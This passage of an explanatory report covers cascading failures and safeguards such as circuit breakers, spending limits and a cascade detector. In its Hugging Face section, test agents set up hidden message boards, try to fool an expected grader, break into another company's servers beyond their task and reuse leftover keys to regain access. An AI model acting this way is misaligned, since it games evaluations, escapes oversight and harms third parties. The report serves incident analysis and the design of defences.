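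Services that needed DynamoDB then failed too. Customers had trouble starting new virtual servers and running code on AWS's Lambda and Fargate services. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the failure spread to the virtual servers and then to the Network Load Balancer, which divides incoming traffic among servers. The automated address system was meant to keep services reachable, but nothing stopped it from leaving a major service without a working address.

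AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the start of the outage to 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. DynamoDB's errors ended at 2:40 a.m. on 20 October, after engineers had restored the addresses. The load balancer's connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., and the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. About 80% of the 14.5-hour outage came after DynamoDB had recovered. The Pragmatic Engineer criticises AWS for not explaining why recovery took so long.

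Thousands of websites and apps failed or slowed down, including Amazon.com, Signal and Snapchat. The failure cascaded from one service to others inside AWS, but for AWS's customers it was a common-cause failure, because they all depended on AWS and did not cause each other to fail. A customer could have reduced the risk by keeping a copy of its service in another region, as long as the copy did not depend on anything in Northern Virginia. The address system was ordinary automation, so this incident did not involve AI either.

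### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists which features of a request to consider, and Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes to keep up with new bots.

Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A query that built a file of features did not specify which database to use, so after the change it also returned entries from a second one. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software allowed up to 200 because it reserved a fixed amount of memory. The new file exceeded 200. Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so it does not fully explain how the file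 passed the limit.

Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in its network. In the newer version of its traffic software, going over the limit caused an error that the program could not handle, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

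Services that relied on the traffic software failed next, including a data store and a login service. Most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because its login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed.

Cloudflare's bot detector had a limit on features to keep it from using too much memory, but when a new file exceeded that limit, all traffic handling stopped instead of only the bot detector. If the software had rejected the new file and kept the previous one, the detector would have been slightly out of date and websites would have stayed online. Cloudflare plans to check its own files as strictly as it checks input from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a product feature everywhere.

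An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' first errors, but finding the cause took much longer. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence.

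At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by letting the data store and the login service bypass the newer traffic software. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and sent out an old, working file at 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of logins and automatic retries overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30, much as in the overload models. All services were normal by 17:06, 5 hours and 38 minutes after the first errors. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, and ThousandEyes notes that the company had another outage on 5 December.

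The outage was a common-cause failure, since every machine received the same file, and it also cascaded through the services that depended on those machines. AI played only a weak part in spreading the failure. The file existed to supply a machine-learning model, but the model did not cause the error.

At both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the fault spread through a channel built to respond quickly to new attacks. Because such a channel can update every machine within minutes, a faulty update can break them all just as quickly. Rapid response to jailbreaks carries the same risk, because a faulty filter update could block ordinary requests across a whole service.

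### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. According to its public summary, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

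The two main accounts of what followed are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report.

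#### The first faults and the missed warnings

Many of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to pass. Many tried a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared, and found they could leave messages there for other agents.

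OpenAI had already received several warnings. In May, agents in training left notes in the same store asking for missing files, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and removed a password the agents had shared. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

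Rebuilding the store removed the messages, but the agents still tended to leave them. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that the more serious cases became more common as training went on. Every copy of the model shared that training. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and that the agent that started the main board did not know about the smaller one. Some of the behaviour therefore had a common cause and did not need to spread from one agent to another.

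#### How the behaviour spread

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. After six hours, 76 had. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

The messages changed what agents did. New agents found results they could use, requests for help, and assignments from agents that had become coordinators. One coordinator took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the others.

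A shared mistake kept this effort going. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their records and reject such answers. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader they expected. Their mistake resembles the false claims that Xie and colleagues planted in small teams, but each agent could have made it independently because they all had access to the same paper.

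Agents searching for clues about the grader went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader was the stronger motive, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

On 11 July one agent reported a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then jumped from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in total. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined because it might help the group. At least one judged it malicious and refused. One post on the shared board could reach hundreds of agents at once, and the sudden rise after a reported success suggests that participation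 did not spread only through one-to-one contact, as it does in the simplest contagion models.

#### How it stopped, and what remained

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents, but they could not identify it. Activity fell sharply afterwards, but the drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered, because so many other agents stopped with them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

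Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, so it had not stopped the agents in response to the attack before then. On 20 July it linked its investigation to Hugging Face's disclosure, stopped the tests and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

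On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has written to shared storage, so other agents may still be able to use it.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data sets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

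OpenAI's main safeguard was isolation, which failed because all the sandboxes could reach the same package store. The company says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached this conclusion already knowing what the agents had done. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

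The evidence is unusually detailed, but Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They did so because most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' work were too long for people to read in full. They warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. This affects the descriptions of agents' motives more than the number of messages.

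The incident was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Copies of the same model, with the same trained habits, faced the same impossible tasks. Messages then drew agents into an attack that most of them would probably not have started alone. AI helped cause the failure and spread it, although people had set the impossible tasks and connected the sandboxes to a shared store.

### The incidents compared

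| Incident | How the failure spread | Role of AI | Time until the source was under control | Time until recovery or full containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Common cause | None | Same day | About 10 days, for 99% of sensors |
| AWS | Cascade between services, common cause among customers | None | 2 hours 52 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare | Both | Weak carrier, through a model's data file | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
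| Hugging Face | Both | Cause and carrier | 5 days, from the first messages to the loss of access | 17 days, to the shutdown of the main model |

In every case, the effects lasted well after someone had dealt with the source. A company that plans only to stop the first fault will underestimate the damage, especially if other services have to recover in a particular order or harmful material stays in storage.

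Early detection did not guarantee a quick response. Cloudflare's test raised an alarm within three minutes, but engineers spent much of the next two hours working on symptoms, and they suspected an attacker when the cause was a faulty file. OpenAI's staff found an earlier message board two weeks before the attack, but they underestimated what their own agents might do and treated the board as part of a test that could continue.

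These four incidents cannot show how often failures spread. They are well documented because they did so much damage, while companies rarely publish detailed accounts of faults that a safeguard stopped from spreading.

### Failures passing between organisations' AI systems

Very little documented evidence shows a failure in one organisation's AI system causing another organisation's to fail. None of these four incidents is a clear example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face did not report that its own AI systems had malfunctioned, and it used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion.

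The closest case is the second OpenAI model, whose agents used what earlier agents had left behind, but both models belonged to the same company. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. This suggests that models from different developers can acquire the same habit, which would be a shared weakness rather than a failure that spread from one to another. The LiteLLM backdoor and malicious add-ons did reach AI systems at many organisations, but attackers had planted the harmful code.

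Such failures may also be hard to recognise. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but at first did not know which model was involved. The connection became clear when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and the two companies compared their records. A less noticeable failure might never lead to such a comparison. If the office agent accepted a wrong price from a supplier's agent, its company's records might show only an ordinary message with a wrong number in it.

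## Mechanisms that stop a spreading failure

The incidents of 2024 to 2026 lasted hours or days, partly because people had to work out what was wrong before they could stop it. Automatic mechanisms can act within seconds, but they respond only to what software can measure.

### The three states of a software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives the breaker three states, named after those of an electrical breaker, so "closed" means requests can flow.

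Suppose the office agent looks up suppliers in a database. While the breaker is *closed*, every request goes through and the breaker counts recent failures. If 20 requests fail within 10 seconds, the breaker *opens* and rejects new requests without contacting the database. After a waiting period, it becomes *half-open* and lets a few trial requests through. If enough of them succeed in a row, the breaker closes and resets its count. If one fails, the breaker opens again and the waiting period restarts.

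The breaker keeps rejecting requests after the database has recovered if the waiting time is too long, and keeps switching between states if it is too short. The default in one of Microsoft's programming tools is five seconds, and the waiting time can grow to minutes if the fault persists. Limiting the trial requests protects a recovering service from a flood of delayed work like the one that overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard in 2025.

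Rejecting requests quickly also protects the program that sends them, because each waiting request uses memory and a connection. If the company sends 10 requests a second and each times out after 30 seconds, 300 will be waiting at once. The breaker counts a failure only when a request times out, so it would open at the twentieth failure, about 32 seconds after the database stops responding. With a two-second timeout, only 20 requests would be waiting, and the breaker would open after about four seconds.

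While the breaker is open, the program needs a fallback, such as using a saved answer, putting the request aside for later or telling the user to try again. Using a saved list of office addresses would do little harm, but the payment agent should probably wait rather than pay an account number that may be out of date. Microsoft also warns against putting one breaker in front of several independent providers, because a fault at one could then block requests to the others. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to open or close a breaker by hand.

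### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

Stopping some failures requires a limit on how much a system does, rather than on how many errors it makes. In a case from Mandiant's 2026 report, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, costing its company about $50,000 and disrupting business transactions, according to Help Net Security. Nobody had attacked the agent. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, explains that it was checking a financial company's ledger when it found a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

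These figures work out to about $3.33 per call and just over four calls a second. A $500 spending limit would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds, and avoided 99% of the cost. The limit has to stop the whole run. A breaker on the formatting tool might have opened sooner, but it would have blocked only that tool, and the agent might have kept making other paid calls.

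It also has to count calls as they happen. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that rented far larger servers than its task needed. Its operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531. AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old, so they can arrive after the money is spent. Records of the calls appear within minutes. Better still, the company's own software can add each call's expected price to a running total before sending the call.

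A limit in the company's software does not stop calls made with stolen keys, because those calls do not pass through that software. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. If the provider had capped spending on those keys at $500, the calls would have stopped after about 15 seconds.

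Spending limits can also miss runaway work that is cheap. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept suggesting new topics to a research agent. Without safeguards, the agent made 500 calls, the maximum in the test, at a simulated cost of $10. A $500 spending limit would not have stopped it. With limits on the number of calls and on how far the agent could follow one topic into another, and a circuit breaker for sudden growth in tasks, the agent made one call. These safeguards prevented the waste, but they probably also kept the agent from doing its research. Forcepoint sells security products and used a simulated source, and it had not seen this attack in real use.

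Limiting individual requests is not enough either. OWASP describes an agent whose cost per turn rises from $0.001 to about $0.50 over 100 turns because it rereads a growing conversation each time. If the cost rises steadily, the whole conversation costs about $25, although no single turn looks expensive. The company therefore needs a limit for each run and another for all runs together, since 20 agents with a $500 limit each can still spend $10,000.

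Setting the limits too low causes failures of its own. An accounting agent may need ten times its usual budget at the end of the year. An attacker can also stop legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget until it reaches the limit.

### Retries, separate pools and load shedding

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If the office agent tries a request three times, and the payment agent and the database software each try three times for every request they receive, one request can become 27. In general, $r$ attempts at each of $k$ layers can produce $r^k$ requests. A common remedy is to allow retries at only one layer and to lengthen the wait after each failure. Adding a random amount to each wait stops thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment. A company can also limit the extra load by capping retries at, say, 10% of ordinary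 requests.

*Separate resource pools* keep one slow service from using everything other services need. Suppose the office agent and the payment agent share 50 database connections. If a document search hangs, the office agent's requests can occupy all 50, and payments stop even though nothing is wrong with the payment agent. Reserving 20 connections for payments prevents this, but those connections may sit unused while the office agent is busy. The same reasoning applies to budgets and accounts. InfoQ recommends giving each agent's workload its own cloud account, so the company can restrict one without affecting the rest.

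*Load shedding* means refusing some requests to complete the others. It can prevent a collapse that spare capacity alone would only delay. Suppose a server can handle 80 requests a second and 90 arrive. The queue grows by 10 every second, so after 40 seconds it contains 400 requests and a new one waits five seconds. If callers give up after five seconds, the server spends all its time on requests that nobody is waiting for. Refusing 10 requests a second from the start would have let it complete the other 80 in time. The company can choose which requests to refuse, such as email summaries before payments. The refusal can also include how long the caller should wait before trying again.

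### Staged release, rollback and emergency shutdown

Retry limits and separate pools do not help when every machine receives the same faulty update. In a *staged release*, the company first gives the update to a small share of machines or users, checks the results, and then extends it. How long it has to wait depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share $q$ of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

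$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose a new version of the office agent's model gets one request in 10,000 badly wrong, and the company sends it 1% of a million daily requests. The chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 63%, and it takes nearly five days for that chance to reach 99%. These figures assume that somebody recognises the bad answer. Crashes and jumps in refusals are much easier to notice, so an urgent filter update can go out in stages of a few minutes each. This would catch the most disruptive faults without leaving users exposed to a new attack for days.

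*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier version. It works well for software and settings, but it cannot recall an email or a payment. Memory is harder to roll back. If a false supplier record entered the office agent's memory on Monday and someone finds it on Friday, restoring Sunday's copy also erases four days of correct notes. The company could instead remove only the notes that relied on the false record, if it can trace them. Guidance by Rittenhouse, Johnson and their colleagues, summarised by Help Net Security, recommends storing every prompt, tool call and response in a form that nobody can alter. It also recommends keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, since an agent that can damage the records might otherwise damage the backups too.

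For an *emergency shutdown*, the same guidance calls for action on four layers at once:

- cancel the agent's credentials and end its sessions
- block its outgoing connections
- disable its tools and preserve its current state
- restrict access to data and record more activity

Doing only one of these can leave a way around it. For example, a command that the agent has already started may keep running after its tools are disabled, and only the block on connections would stop it from sending data out. The guidance also recommends that circuit breakers suspend an agent without waiting for a person to confirm, because an agent may carry on after a warning that would make a person pause.

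Stopping an agent suddenly can create a new fault. If the payment agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay again when it restarts. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank reject the second attempt. Someone also has to remove whatever the stopped agents left in shared storage, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### Errors that look like good answers

A circuit breaker that counts errors works when a failed component returns an error or no answer. But when a language model invents a bank account number, its answer usually arrives on time, in the right format and with a success code. A payment agent then accepts the number and produces output that looks just as normal, so the breaker counts no errors, however many agents repeat the number.

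A company can set the circuit breaker to count events more closely tied to the harm, such as payments to new accounts or claims that contradict the company's records. If the payment agent normally pays two new accounts a day, the breaker could stop all payments when it pays a tenth new account within an hour, and keep them stopped until someone investigates. But the company has to know in advance what to count, and a single large payment to a false account would still go through.

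*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence between agents instead of the content of their messages. It tracks four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results and the agents' behaviour as they carry out tasks. After each turn, it estimates how much agent $i$'s recent activity helps predict what agent $j$ does, beyond what $j$'s own past predicts. This does not prove that $i$ caused $j$'s behaviour. CASPIAN calculates an estimate for every pair of agents in each channel, then combines the channels into one table of influences.

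Mathematically, such a table breaks down into patterns, each with its own senders, receivers and strength. The strengths are called *singular values*. CASPIAN uses the two largest, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and the gap between them:

$$g=1-\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

In ordinary teamwork, one pattern of influence tends to dominate, so the gap between the strongest and second-strongest patterns is large. In a cascade, total influence grows and the gap narrows. For example, if $\lambda_1$ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 in one turn and $\lambda_2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the gap as a fraction of $\lambda_1$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. CASPIAN then issues a first warning because the total strength and the strongest pattern have both grown while the gap has shrunk.

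It then raises a full alarm at once if it finds a path along which every link is strong and either a sudden change in the ratio of the two values or a spread across channels. Otherwise, it waits for $1/g$ turns, rounded up, which is three in this example. It raises the alarm if the warning holds for at least half of those turns and at least one of them shows a sudden change or a spread across channels.

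The formulas in the paper do not quite match this description. As printed, the check for a sudden change always passes after a first warning, because it compares the fall in the gap with the same number divided by the previous ratio, which is below 1. The path check also always passes if a single link counts as a path, because the strongest link cannot be weaker than the weighted average it has to match. Venkatesh and colleagues report that removing the path check changed their results, so their software probably applies a stricter rule. Anyone rebuilding CASPIAN from the paper alone could get a different detector.

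### How well CASPIAN detects cascades

The researchers ran 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, 558 with attacks and 169 without, in each of four multi-agent frameworks. The table shows results for one of these, AutoGen, with every detector set to a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Individual messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
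| Language model as judge | The last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Language model as judge | The complete record, afterwards | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| BlindGuard | Connections between agents | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | Influence across four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% |

Across all the frameworks, CASPIAN detected 61.2% of attacks from messages alone, 75.3% with memory and tools added, and 79.0% with all four channels. It added less than 1% to the running time. The figures for another framework, LLM Debate, are less reliable. The paper's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 84.2%, but no rate in its breakdown by type of attack exceeds 76.1%, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it.

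CASPIAN also tries to identify the agent where the cascade began, which would let a company disconnect that agent and keep the rest running. In AutoGen, its first guess was right for 86.0% of successful attacks in one benchmark and 83.2% in the other. Disconnecting only that agent would miss the source in the remaining attacks, and other agents that had already accepted the error would still be running.

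A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a mechanism that stops work automatically. If one run in 1,000 contained a cascade, only about 1.7% of CASPIAN's alarms would be real, and the company would interrupt one in twenty of its harmless runs. A genuine change of company policy might also set off an alarm, because this too can quickly change what every agent does. CASPIAN would make more sense as a trigger for a closer check, such as looking up the claims that are spreading, than as an emergency stop.

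The tests did not measure how much damage an automatic response would prevent. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, detection without blocking achieved almost nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues also leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knows the method might spread a false claim slowly enough to keep the gap wide.

### When a safeguard itself fails

The company has to choose whether the agent's requests stop (*failing closed*) or continue unchecked (*failing open*) when a filter crashes, runs out of memory or loses its connection. Churchill blames the accounting agent's bill partly on failing open, because the agent carried on after its formatting tool failed.

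A simple rule is to block an action if

$$pL>c$$

where $p$ is the probability that it is harmful, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $c$ is the cost of delaying it. Suppose one email in 10,000 is malicious and a delay costs $2. If a malicious email could lead the office agent to send out the customer list, at a loss of $500,000, the expected loss is $50 per email and the agent should wait. If the agent can only write a summary for an employee, and a false summary costs $100 to put right, the expected loss is one cent and the agent may as well continue.

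The rule can mislead if an attacker caused the failure. Someone who can crash the filter will do so just before sending the malicious email, and $p$ is then far higher than one in 10,000. Failing closed keeps the customer list from that attacker but gives anyone who just wants to disrupt the company an easy way to do it. A company can reduce both risks by letting the agent keep reading and drafting while holding anything it tries to send outside the company. It can also run a simpler backup filter, or keep using the last working version when an update is faulty.

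Somebody has to make this choice for each action before a failure, because otherwise the software's default settings often determine it. If a program reads a missing score as zero, that zero may mean "harmless" in one system and "block" in another, as it could at Cloudflare.

### Circuit breakers on financial markets

Exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades, and two crashes show how much their design matters. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. A joint report by the US securities and futures regulators described high-speed traders passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

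At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in these futures for five seconds because the next orders would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. One event is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits closely. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, so the pause gave buyers a chance to return.

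The pause did not protect the markets linked to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. The breakers for the whole stock market did not trip. Regulators responded by adding breakers for individual shares. For a company with several agents, this suggests that pausing one agent may also require pausing the agents that depend on its output.

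China's circuit breakers failed to calm the market and may have made the panic worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the breakers that evening.

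The limits were only two percentage points apart. After the first pause, investors had reason to sell before the second limit locked them in until the next day, and their selling brought that limit closer. The regulator itself referred to this "magnet effect". Worries about China's economy and currency were also pushing prices down, so the breakers were probably not the only cause of the fall.

People and programs can adapt to a limit. If a company stops all payments after 50 in an hour, employees may rush theirs through as the count approaches 50. An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it by sending 49 an hour, or 1,176 a day. The company therefore also needs a limit on total payments and a way to let urgent ones through.

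### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Ways to achieve this include backup and *fail-safe* plans, which keep a system safe when part of it fails. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

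Developers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later work. It is less clear whether this requirement covers the office agent, whose memory changes while its model stays the same. Article 15 sets no error threshold, waiting time or spending limit, and it does not specifically require a circuit breaker. Article 14 comes closer by requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

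These rules would not cover most office assistants, but they could cover one that screened job applicants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 15 will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.
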